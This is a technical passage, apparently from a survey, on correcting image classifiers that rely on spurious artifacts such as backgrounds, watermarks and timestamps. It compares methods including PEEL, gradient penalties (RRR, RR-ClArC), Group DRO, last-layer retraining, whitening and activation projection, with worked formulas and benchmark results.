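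Training a network to ignore some artifacts can make it less accurate when others are reversed. Alavi added four more artifacts to the cat and dog images: a second patch, a dot in the centre, a stripe and a checkerboard texture. The training edits covered only the original four. Average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% on groups in which only the new artifacts were reversed. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups and improved in none.

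In this experiment, when the edits covered only some of the eight artifacts, the network relied more heavily on the rest. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal this, since it was still 99.2% on images with the usual artifacts. Covering all eight raised worst-group accuracy from 0.0% to 68.6%. The artifacts were artificial and unrelated to one another, so covering one artifact might still reduce reliance on a similar one, such as another kind of watermark.

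### How many false accepts training can tolerate

In the linear model, a false accept reverses the core feature but keeps the old label. Suppose the core feature agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the images. If a share $\delta$ of the training images are false accepts, the agreement falls to $p - \delta(2p-1)$. The worst group stays correct as long as the core feature is still stronger than all uncovered artifacts together, which requires $\delta$ to be below

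$$\delta^* = \frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}$$

Here $R$ is the total strength of the uncovered artifacts, and $\sigma(R) = 1/(1+e^{-R})$ converts log-odds to a probability. For a single uncovered artifact, $\sigma(R)$ is the share of training labels it matches. With $p = 0.95$ and an artifact that matches the label in 80% of the images, the tolerance is $(0.95-0.80)/0.90 = 0.17$.

| Uncovered artifacts | Tolerance for false accepts |
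|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One that agrees in 80% of images | 17% |
| One that agrees in 90% of images | 6% |
| Two that each agree in 80% of images | 1% |

Damaged objects do more harm when the edits miss an artifact. If the edits cover every artifact, no other feature predicts the false labels, and the core feature remains the best predictor until half of the edits are wrong. A missed artifact still matches the label when the core feature does not, so each damaged image that is wrongly accepted pushes the classifier towards the artifact.

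Alavi tested this on the bird photographs by pasting a bird of the other type into some edited images without changing the label. When only the background was covered, a 5% rate of these false accepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The network had largely stopped using the bird to classify the image. On test images with a swapped bird, the share of predictions that matched the new bird fell from 90% to 18%.

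The formula had predicted a tolerance of 10% in this case, which was too high. Alavi then extended it to classes of unequal size. One class made up only 21% of the training images, and a network biased towards the larger class needs more evidence from the core feature to recognise the smaller one. The extension lowers the predicted tolerance from 10% to 3% with only the background covered, and from 50% to 21% with both artifacts covered. The new values match the points at which accuracy broke down, but Alavi extended the formula only after it had failed, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

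The cats-and-dogs results also differed from the theory in having no sharp threshold. With all four artifacts covered, worst-group accuracy fell gradually, from 73.3% with no false accepts to 54.7% with 30% false accepts. A developer should therefore treat $\delta^*$ as a rough guide and not assume that any rate below it is harmless.

In the theory's noiseless case, where an uncovered artifact agrees with every training label, even a single false accept can make the classifier ignore the core feature completely. The core feature gives the wrong label for that image, so a classifier that fits every image perfectly ends up using the artifact, which always matches the label. In a simulation with 1,000 training points, one false accept reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A genuine image in which the artifact disagrees with the label prevents this, and penalising large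 weights makes the classifier more tolerant of false accepts.

The bird network, too, did worse when it was trained until it fitted every image. With 5% false accepts and only the background covered, fitting every image reduced its worst-group accuracy from 63.4% to 47.2%. It made no such difference with both artifacts covered.

A consistency term also increases the damage, as expected when edits change the core feature. With both artifacts covered and 10% false accepts, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the term and 96.9% without it.

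### Choosing and checking the edits with PEEL

Alavi combines these ideas in a procedure called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), which needs no group labels.

1. Propose several kinds of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply each kind to held-out images, and discard the results that an automatic validator rejects.
3. Measure how much each kind of edit changes the network's output. Keep the kinds that change it more than harmless edits such as mirroring the picture.
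4. Audit 50 accepted edits of each remaining kind, and drop the kind if its false-accept rate could plausibly exceed 15%.
5. Retrain the network from its initial weights on images edited in the remaining ways, then repeat the search until it finds nothing new.

(A cheaper version retrains only the last layer.)

Replacing the bird changes the output, as editing an artifact does, so step 3 cannot distinguish an artifact from the core feature, and the audit has to. In the bird experiments, one of the proposed edits always replaced the bird with one of the other type. The audit rejected this edit, and PEEL reached 98.2% worst-group accuracy, the same as when the developer specifies both artifacts. Without the audit, it reached 85.6%.

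This case was easy to audit because each kind of edit was either always harmful or always harmless. A real editor may damage only a few objects. If none of the 50 edits is bad, the developer can be 95% confident that the false-accept rate is below 5.8%, since $0.942^{50} \approx 0.05$. That bound is too high when the tolerance is 3%, as it was for birds with only the background covered. To show that the rate is below 3% with the same confidence, the developer would need to inspect 99 edits and find none bad.

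PEEL still needs someone to propose the edits, but an extended version, mistake-driven PEEL (MD-PEEL), derives them from the network's errors. It compares difficult images, which the network gets wrong or barely right, with easy ones, which it classifies correctly and confidently. On Waterbirds, 93% of the difficult landbirds were on water, but none of the easy ones were. A vision-language model describes both sets of images, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as that a seaside setting is more common among the difficult landbirds. The system then tests each hypothesis by adding or removing the feature.

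The harmless edits used for comparison have to be of the same kind as the edit under test. Alavi first compared new backgrounds with slight changes in brightness and blur. By that standard, 10 of 30 placebo edits also appeared to matter, including some that only swapped a background for another of the same type. Adding placebos to the comparison removed these false alarms without changing the final choice of edits.

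The table gives worst-group accuracy on six benchmarks. "Exact" edits use the separate layers that the benchmark's images were composed from, which do not exist for the last three benchmarks. "Generated" edits come from an image generator. The right-hand column shows the best competing method that uses group labels.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | PEEL, exact edits | MD-PEEL, exact edits | MD-PEEL, generated edits | Best with group labels |
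|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with two artifacts | 66.5% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| Blond hair in portraits | 44.8% | – | – | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one task | 55.1% | – | – | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many task | 34.1% | – | – | 46.5% | 44.1% |

With exact edits, both versions did better than every method that used group labels. On UrbanCars, PEEL avoided the Whac-A-Mole effect, with a background gap of −0.5 and an object gap of −2.1. But the exact edits use the same process that produced the test images, as background swapping does, and MD-PEEL only had to choose among three such edits. The results show what near-complete coverage can achieve, but they don't indicate what a developer with ordinary photographs can expect. Alavi did not tune the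 competing methods, so some may score below their published results.

### Why generated edits did worse

Damage to the object was preventable. In a pilot study, Alavi used InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. It redrew the object in at least 75% of the bird and car images. A vision-language model checked whether the object was unchanged, but the object had changed in 39% to 81% of the edits the checker accepted. Pasting the original object back, or repainting only the area outside an automatically drawn mask, reduced these changes to almost zero. In the later experiments with masks, the generator damaged at most 0.3% of the objects in the training images.

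Many edits still did not change the artifact. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted test edits changed the true type of background. This is a lower bound on how often the edits worked, because some instructions, such as adding a sailboat, did not ask for a different background. But the validator often accepted failed edits. In the pilot study on Waterbirds, it marked 92.5% of the edits as applied, but only 53% of the accepted ones had the requested background.

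If an edit leaves the background unchanged, the image still has the artifact, so failed edits reduce coverage much as leaving images unedited would. None of the editors could reliably add or remove a watermark, and the runs with generated edits never covered it. But the missed watermark does not explain most of the shortfall on the birds with two artifacts, because exact edits of the background alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4% on that task, compared with 78.9% for generated edits. A developer should therefore check that an edit both changed the artifact and preserved the object.

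The edits failed on the portraits for a different reason. The artifact is the person's sex, which cannot be cut out and replaced like a background. In one run, the audit rejected the edit that turned people into men, because 11 of 33 examples seemed to change the person's hair colour or identity. The audit kept an edit that added or removed beards and an irrelevant one about sports stadiums, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%. In the other two runs, the audit rejected every edit, which left the network uncorrected.

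Alavi also automated the search further, which made matters worse. A network was trained to generate edits that change the classifier's answer, and CLIP was used to check that the object's class stayed the same. On the cats and dogs, the edits covered most of the image with stripes, erasing the animal. CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that had altered the animal, and 92% of such edits on the bird photographs. A search for edits that change the classifier's answer and pass the check tends to find edits that the check wrongly accepts. When a perfect check replaced CLIP, the search found almost no useful edits, and worst-group accuracy on the birds stayed close to that of ordinary training.

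Generated edits also take much longer. Editing the training images took between 2.2 and 14.1 hours of GPU time per dataset, while the whole PEEL procedure with exact edits took less than 20 minutes. Choosing the edits carefully may not always be worth the effort. In a test on sentence pairs instead of images, training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting gave 64.7% accuracy on a challenge set, while using MD-PEEL to choose what to rewrite gave 62.8%.

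## Fine-tuning with a penalty on the artifact or a weight on rare groups

A developer who can't edit an artifact reliably can change the training objective instead of the images. The new objective can penalise the network for relying on the artifact, or give more weight to the groups in which the artifact leads to wrong predictions.

### Penalising the artifact's pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty on the input gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes with each pixel. For a training image $n$, a person draws a mask $A_n$ that is 1 on the artifact and 0 elsewhere. Apart from the usual penalty on large weights, the training minimises

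$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\ln \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\ln \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2$$

Here $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $d$ runs over the pixels. The first term is the classification loss. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is large if small changes to the artifact's pixels would change the predicted probabilities. The method, RRR for short, has no term to enlarge the gradient on the core feature, because nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be.

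Ross and colleagues tested RRR on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, a small network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. Adding the penalty raised the test score to 96%, the same score that this kind of network reaches on digits without squares.

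Only some images need masks. On tiny artificial images that a network could classify by either of two rules, masks on about 5% of the images made it switch rules. Fifty masked images, or 0.2%, were enough if every training batch included some of them. Ross and colleagues also have a version for developers who don't know what the artifact is. They train a network, mask the pixels with the largest gradients, and train another network to avoid those pixels. One round restored accuracy on the digits, but some later networks used the squares again.

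A mask only helps if the artifact is confined to part of the image. A change in brightness affects every pixel, so its mask covers the whole image, and the penalty discourages the network from using the core feature too. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) tried RRR on the hand X-rays, where some images from one age group were brightened. VGG-16's accuracy on brightened test images was 49.8% with and without RRR. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues left RRR out of their experiment with brightened chest X-rays because they considered the artifact impossible to localise.

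### Penalising the artifact's direction

RR-ClArC, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to the activations $a$ at layer $l$. It replaces the mask with the artifact's vector $v$, so it needs to know which images have the artifact but not where the artifact is. The loss for one image is

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda\Big(\nabla_a\big[m\cdot g(a)\big]\cdot v\Big)^2$$

where $g(a)$ holds the class scores and $m$ has one number per class. The layers up to $l$ stay frozen, as in A-ClArC.

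In the model from the first section, the activation $a_1$ measures the core feature, $a_2$ is 1 if the artifact is present, and $v = (0, 1)$. Suppose the head computes one score, $w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2$, with weights $(1, 2)$. The score's gradient with respect to the activations is also $(1, 2)$, so the penalty is $w_2^2 = 4$, and its derivative with respect to the weights is $(0, 4)$. With $\lambda = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, one step on the penalty alone changes the weights to $(1, 1.6)$. After ten steps, $w_2$ is 0.21 and $w_1$ is still 1. In real training, the classification loss pushes $w_2$ back up as long as the artifact helps to predict the labels, so $\lambda$ determines the final value of $w_2$.

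An inaccurate vector also changes how the head uses the core feature. With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the first step gives $(0.74, 1.65)$, which reduces the core feature's weight by a quarter. The penalty is zero only when the weights are in the ratio 4 to −3. If the core feature counts in favour of a class, the artifact must count against that class, so the head still uses the artifact.

The vector $m$ selects the classes to correct. To correct one class, the developer sets that class's entry to 1 and the others to 0. To correct all classes, Dreyer and colleagues give each entry a new random sign for each image. If all the signs were equal and the artifact raised one class's score and lowered another's by the same amount, the two effects would cancel and the penalty would not capture them.

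The researchers fine-tuned three networks for ten epochs on each of four datasets. One artifact was a barely visible text message hidden in the least significant bits of the pixels. Another was a timestamp on half of the ImageNet images of tench, a fish. To make the networks more sensitive to it, they also put the timestamp on 0.1% of all images and relabelled these "tench", so this artifact was partly a backdoor trigger. The fourth dataset came from CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which shirt collars rarely occur with blond hair.

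The table gives accuracy on images with the artifact, after ordinary fine-tuning and after RR-ClArC. For the collars, these are unedited photographs.

| Images and artifact | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, brightness | 49.8% → 77.7% | 46.3% → 74.2% | 44.3% → 70.3% |
| Skin lesions, hidden message | 34.9% → 57.0% | 56.8% → 71.2% | 62.9% → 75.6% |
| ImageNet, timestamp | 43.5% → 62.6% | 52.9% → 64.0% | 53.2% → 70.8% |
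| Portraits, collar | 82.8% → 92.6% | 58.3% → 75.3% | 58.3% → 77.6% |

Accuracy rose in all twelve cases. On skin lesions without the hidden message, however, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.7%, with standard errors below one point. The figures therefore do not fully support Dreyer and colleagues' claim that accuracy on clean images did not suffer significantly. They expect some loss if the artifact's direction overlaps with those of useful features.

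Correcting only one class can avoid some of this damage. Timestamps are irrelevant to recognising a tench, but digits help to identify a digital clock. Penalising only the tench score preserved accuracy on the 20 classes that react most strongly to timestamps, while A-ClArC reduced it in all three networks. However, the network as a whole does not become invariant to timestamps, so a timestamp can still raise the "digital clock" score on a picture of a goldfish.

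RR-ClArC increased the training time of VGG-16 by about 20% on average, because it computes gradients only back to layer $l$. RRR computes them back to the pixels and increased training time by about 73%. With EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesion images, RRR took 13 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

### A low penalty does not prove that the artifact is gone

The main objection to both methods is that a network can have small gradients on the artifact and still use it. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes retraining that altered networks' attribution maps but barely changed their accuracy. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) concludes from theory and experiments that common explanation methods are easy to manipulate, so they should not be used as proof that a network decides sensibly.

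Suppose two pixels of a watermark, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have the same value in every real image, but the mask covers only $x_1$. The scores $x_1$, $x_2$ and $5x_1 - 4x_2$ are then equal on all real images, although their gradients are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(5, -4)$. A network can reduce the penalty to zero by switching from $x_1$ to $x_2$, without changing any prediction on real images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* proposes keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which real images vary. All three gradients then become $(0.5, 0.5)$, which shows that all three scores depend on the watermark. But finding those directions takes a lot of computation for a dataset like ImageNet.

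A gradient also describes only very small changes, whereas an artifact is usually either present or absent. Suppose the head adds this amount to a class score:

$$5\max(0,\,a_2 - 0.4) - 5\max(0,\,a_2 - 0.6)$$

The amount is 0 without the artifact ($a_2 = 0$) and 1 with it ($a_2 = 1$), and its gradient is zero at both points. The RR-ClArC penalty is therefore zero on every training image, even though inserting the artifact raises the score by 1.

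When a developer fine-tunes with a penalty, the training images still contain the artifact, so the classification loss favours any solution that keeps using the artifact without incurring the penalty.

The timestamp results of Dreyer and colleagues suggest that this concern matters in practice. They measured the share of LRP relevance that fell on the timestamp. In VGG-16, RRR reduced it from 19.6% to 6.8%, and RR-ClArC reduced it to 8.7%. Although RRR reduced this share more, its network classified only 49.6% of timestamped images correctly, compared with 62.6% for RR-ClArC. The same RRR network classified 68.6% of clean images correctly.

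RR-ClArC's own measure can also be misleading. In EfficientNet-B0, the average sensitivity along the collar vector fell almost to zero, but the collar still received 21.3% of the relevance, compared with 26.1% without the penalty. Accuracy on portraits with collars rose by 19 points, so the correction had an effect, but a smaller one than the drop in sensitivity suggests.

The penalty is only a means of training, so it seems right to judge the result by tests that were not part of the loss. The accuracy gains in the table are evidence of this kind. Inserting the artifact into an image's pixels is a particularly useful test because it measures the effect of the full change instead of estimating it from a gradient. If the developer uses a test to choose $\lambda$, however, that test is no longer independent, and the final check needs other images.

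### Choosing the weight of the penalty

Dreyer and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 50 to $10^{12}$ for RR-ClArC. On hand X-rays, the best value on the validation set was $10^8$ for VGG-16 and $5 \cdot 10^{11}$ for EfficientNet-B0. The values they chose for RRR ranged from 0.05 to $5 \cdot 10^6$ across networks and datasets. Part of this spread probably comes from scale, since doubling the length of $v$ quadruples the penalty. A value that worked in one paper is therefore a poor guide for another network, and a developer has to search over many powers of ten.

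As $\lambda$ increases, accuracy on images with the artifact rises and then falls, and the artifact's relevance is lowest near the peak. Beyond the peak, the attribution maps for X-rays and skin lesions no longer made sense. In the example with two activations, each step multiplies $w_2$ by $1 - 0.2\lambda$, so the weight grows in magnitude at every step when $\lambda$ is above 10.

Ordinary validation accuracy doesn't reveal the turning point if the validation images share the artifact. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda$ until the penalty and the classification loss are about equally large. In their experiment, setting $\lambda$ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference. This rule needs no images from rare groups, so it is a reasonable starting point. If such images are available, accuracy on them is a more direct guide, though it has the small-sample problem that Delzer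 and Bender found.

### Raising the weight of the worst group

Group DRO, the objective that earlier sections used for comparison, needs neither a mask nor a vector. It needs a group label for every training image, and it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. Switching abruptly from one group to another makes training unstable. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore give each group a weight $q_g$ and adjust it gradually. At each step, they draw an example from a group $g$, compute its loss $\ell$ and update

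$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell$$

with step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$. Between the two updates, they rescale the group weights to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start at 0.5 each and have losses of 0.2 and 2.0. With $\eta_q = 0.1$ and ten updates for each group at these losses, the weights become 0.14 and 0.86. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

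Group DRO stops working once the network fits every training image, because all the group losses are then close to zero and there is no high-loss group to weight more heavily. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on hair colour in CelebA, where the artifact is the person's sex. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Settings | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | Hair colour, ordinary | Hair colour, Group DRO |
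|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With default settings, a network trained with Group DRO classified every training image correctly, yet its worst-group test accuracy on hair colour was no better than with ordinary training. A strong penalty on large weights, or stopping early, kept the network from fitting all the images, and Group DRO then kept the training errors from concentrating in the rare groups.

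Such measures help less when the group that matters most is tiny. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in this group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. A higher weight increases the influence of those 56 images on training but adds no new examples.

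Sagawa and colleagues partly compensate by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.04 for a group of 3,000, so training keeps emphasising the small group even when its loss is low. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. A larger $C$ favoured the small groups to the detriment of the large ones.

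If a group has no images, the objective contains no loss for it, so Group DRO can't correct the network. RR-ClArC can still work in that case, as Delzer and Bender point out, as long as at least one class has images both with and without the artifact, which are needed to estimate $v$.

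## Lowering the cost of correcting a large model

Fine-tuning with inserted artifacts, penalties or group weights passes every training image through the network many times. Correcting a large network may not need all of that computation.

### Counting the computation

A forward pass runs an image through the network once. Training also requires a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change and takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Full fine-tuning therefore takes the computation of about three forward passes per image in each epoch, or about 30 over ten epochs.

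Freezing layers saves computation because their activations for each image stay the same, so a developer can compute them once and store them. Retraining only the last layer then takes about one forward pass per image, or two if the developer also stores activations for a copy with the artifact inserted. The training itself adds almost no computation. If the developer instead trains the layers that make up the top quarter of the computation, computing the stored activations takes 0.75 of a pass per image, and ten epochs of training take $10 \cdot 3 \cdot 0.25 = 7.5$ passes.

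To put this in hours, suppose the network is a transformer with a billion weights that divides each image into 256 patches. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight and patch, or $5 \cdot 10^{11}$ in all. On a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second, correcting the network on a million images would take this long:

| Training | Forward passes per image | Time |
|---|---|---|
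| All layers, ten epochs | 30 | 43 hours |
| Top quarter, stored activations | 8.25 | 12 hours |
| Last layer, originals and edited copies | 2 | 2.8 hours |
| Last layer, originals only | 1 | 1.4 hours |

Storing activations can offset some of the saving. The last layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 numbers per image, which comes to about 8 gigabytes for a million images. The output of the third of its four blocks has $1024 \cdot 14 \cdot 14 = 200{,}704$ numbers per image, or about 800 gigabytes for a million images. Stored activations also fix the cropping and colours of each image, whereas ordinary training usually varies them in every epoch.

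Two days on one processor is practical for a single correction. But a developer has to repeat the training for each new artifact, then retest the network because the new weights can change any prediction. Changing the early layers can also damage unrelated abilities. For example, the encoder that Zaazou and Thomas trained on birds could no longer reliably recognise scenes. If the feature extractor stays frozen, any other heads that use it receive the same activations as before.

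### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which earlier sections used for comparison, has three steps.

1. Run held-out images with group labels through the network and store the activations that enter the last layer.
2. Discard images at random until all groups are the same size.
3. Fit a new last layer to the remaining activations by logistic regression.

The rarest group limits the amount of data. With four groups and only 100 images in the rarest, the new layer has 400 images to learn from.

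DFR performs well for the compute it uses. In the benchmarks that Alavi ran, its worst-group accuracy was 2.3 to 6.4 points higher than Group DRO's on five of the six datasets, although Group DRO trains the whole network. On the one-to-one task of Spawrious, DFR's accuracy was 8.2 points lower.

The lower-compute version of PEEL, Alavi's procedure for choosing edits, also retrains only the last layer, but it uses edited images instead of group labels. On the bird photographs with two artifacts, it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 95.7%, compared with 98.2% when the whole network was retrained. Retraining only the last layer therefore achieved more than 90% of the gain from retraining the whole network.

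The result was very different for the small network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four artifacts. Retraining the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. DFR reached 43.6%, still worse than guessing.

Alavi's explanation is that this network never learned to represent the animals, because the artifacts predicted the labels so well. In the two-activation model from the first section, a new head can give the core feature $a_1$ more weight and the artifact $a_2$ less, but no head can recover $a_1$ if the feature extractor outputs only $a_2$. The bird network was pretrained on ImageNet, which has dozens of bird classes, so it could recognise birds before it was trained on images with the artifacts.

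The two experiments also differ in network size, task difficulty and the number of artifacts, so they don't isolate the effect of pretraining. But retraining the last layer takes so little compute that it makes sense to try it first. If accuracy stays low on the groups where the artifact is misleading, even with balanced or well-edited data, the lower layers probably need training too.

The edits have to be good in either case. On the portraits, where generated edits failed, Alavi retrained only the last layer. The same retraining without edits gave 43.5%, slightly more than the 42.8% with them.

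### Whitening the activations first

A developer without group labels or edited images can still make the last layer less dependent on some artifacts by rescaling the activations before fitting the layer, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) do in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*.

Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on squared weights, which favours features that vary a lot. Suppose the core feature takes the values 1 and −1, and the artifact takes the values 5 and −5. To move the score by 1, the core feature needs a weight of 1 and the artifact needs a weight of 0.2. The squared weights are 1 and 0.04, so the penalty is 25 times smaller for the artifact.

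*Whitening* removes this advantage. It subtracts the mean from the activations, finds the uncorrelated directions in which they vary (the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix), and divides the coordinate along each direction by its standard deviation. If $u_k$ is the weight on the rescaled coordinate $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the variance along that direction before rescaling, the penalty changes from

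$$\sum_k \frac{u_k^2}{\lambda_k} \qquad \text{to} \qquad \sum_k u_k^2.$$

The developer can then convert the fitted weights back to the original activations, so the corrected network is as fast as before.

Holstege and colleagues prove a result for an idealised dataset with one core feature, one artifact and more noise features than examples. In their illustration, the artifact is five times as large as the core feature and agrees with 90% of the training labels. With these settings, their formula gives a typical contribution to the score of 0.97 from the core feature and 0.02 from the artifact.

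On real data, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and refitted its last layer. Refitting on whitened rather than raw activations raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points and also helped significantly on hair colour in CelebA. Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are the artifact.

Rescaling each activation separately to a variance of 1 is not enough. If 100 activations respond to the background in the same way, each has a variance of 1 after rescaling, but their shared direction has a variance of 100. On Waterbirds, this simpler rescaling gave a worst-group accuracy 23.6 points lower than whitening did.

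Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other two datasets, probably because DFR had already moved the classifier away from the highest-variance directions in those datasets.

The method assumes that artifacts vary more than core features, which is a better fit for backgrounds than for small watermarks. A faint watermark on a few images adds little variance, so whitening could make it easier for the classifier to use. Whitening also inflates noise in directions with almost no variance, because it divides by a tiny standard deviation. Holstege and colleagues limit this by using an adjusted estimate of the covariance matrix.

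### Projecting the artifact out

P-ClArC is the correction without fine-tuning that Anders and colleagues build from their formula for removing an artifact:

$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)\,x + vv^\top z$$

Here $z$ is the mean activation of clean images, so every image gets an average clean image's value along the artifact's vector $v$.

If the next layer computes $Wx + b$, the correction can become part of its weights:

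$$W h(x) + b = \underbrace{W(I - vv^\top)}_{W'}\,x + \underbrace{W vv^\top z + b}_{b'}$$

The corrected network has the same size and speed as the original only if no nonlinear step comes between the projection and the next layer. Otherwise the projection has to remain a separate step.

If the head has weights $(1, 2)$ on the core feature and the artifact, $v = (0, 1)$ gives new weights $(1, 0)$, so the head ignores the artifact and uses the core feature as before. The inaccurate vector $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ gives $(-0.32, 0.24)$, so the core feature counts against the class it should support. During fine-tuning, the classification loss would penalize this change, but P-ClArC has no such loss.

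Even an accurate vector can cause harm, because removing the artifact also removes any useful information along $v$. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Reactive Model Correction* with images of skin lesions, where one artifact is the reflection of a bright light. Clean images with pale skin or white patches also had high values along the reflection vector, and those features may matter for the diagnosis.

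They also generated pictures of ten classes of artificial birds and placed ten background objects only in pictures of one class. Projecting out the vectors for all ten objects reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 93.3% to 3.6% in ResNet-18, from 91.8% to 4.6% in VGG-16, and from 86.6% to 10.7% in EfficientNet-B0. Random guessing would give 10%. In EfficientNet-B0, the cosine similarity between an object's vector and the average direction of a class reached 0.90, so removing the objects also removed much of what distinguished the birds.

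Poor estimates of the vectors are unlikely to be the main cause. Bareeva and colleagues computed the vectors as a difference of means, the method earlier experiments had favoured, using generated images with and without the artifact. For a green box in the background, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the true shift in ResNet-18, compared with 0.56 for a vector from the original training images.

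### Projecting only when necessary

Reactive Class Artifact Compensation (R-ClArC) applies the projection only to images that meet a condition. Suppose a network uses hurdles as evidence for horses, and the hurdle vector overlaps with the direction for stripes. Removing the hurdle vector from every image would make zebras harder to recognise, so R-ClArC can remove it only when the network predicts "horse". Images that the network already recognises as zebras are then unchanged.

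Bareeva and colleagues list five possible conditions:

| Apply the projection if | Test |
|---|---|
| The network predicts a class associated with the artifact | Look at the highest class score |
| The image contains the artifact | Run a linear classifier on the activations |
| The prediction relies on the artifact | Compute an attribution map |
| The network seems to be following a known bad strategy | Compare activations and attributions with known clusters |
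| An expert considers it necessary | Have the expert inspect the image and its explanations |

The first forward pass shows whether the condition holds. If it does, the layers above the projection run again, which takes little compute when the projection is near the output. Testing for reliance takes much more compute than testing for the predicted class, because an attribution map requires a backward pass for each image. None of these corrections can be built permanently into the weights, because the network has to apply them only to images that meet the condition.

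The researchers tested the conditions on the predicted class and the presence of the artifact, separately and together. On skin lesions, they corrected for reflections, band-aids and skin markers. Accuracy on clean images was as follows:

| Network | No correction | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, class | R-ClArC, artifact | R-ClArC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
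| VGG-16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |

R-ClArC clearly prevents most of the harm to clean images. Whether it also corrects the affected ones is less clear. With a reflection inserted into every test image, accuracy was:

| Network | No correction | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, class | R-ClArC, artifact | R-ClArC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
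| ResNet-18 | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 50.3% |
| VGG-16 | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 63.0% |

The paper describes R-ClArC as consistently better than no correction on these images, but the artifact condition made ResNet-18 worse. In VGG-16, it recovered only a small part of what P-ClArC did. The reflection detector probably missed many of the inserted reflections, although it classified 93.4% of held-out images correctly. A developer should therefore test the detector on inserted artifacts too.

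The best condition depends on how the artifact is related to the classes. In another experiment, a green box was a backdoor trigger for one of two classes of artificial birds. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 98.8% to 40.1% with P-ClArC. It fell to the same level with the class condition, because ordinary birds of the target class also met that condition. With the artifact condition, accuracy was 97.6% on clean pictures and rose from 12.1% to 97.0% on pictures with the box.

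The same projection failed in the other two networks, where accuracy on pictures with the box fell even when P-ClArC applied it to every image. Removing one direction may not be enough if the network encodes the artifact in several, and choosing which images to project cannot fix that.

### Editing the weights of one layer

The paired edit that Yang and colleagues proposed changes weights but needs very few images. A layer's weight matrix $W$ turns an input $k$ into an output $Wk$. Let $k^*$ be the input that an affected image produces at this layer, and $y^*$ the output that its cleansed copy produces. The new weights are

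$$W' = W + u\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

where $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over the layer's usual inputs. The method chooses the vector $u$ to bring $W'k^*$ as close as possible to $y^*$. The change is the product of a single column and a single row, which makes it a *rank-one* edit.

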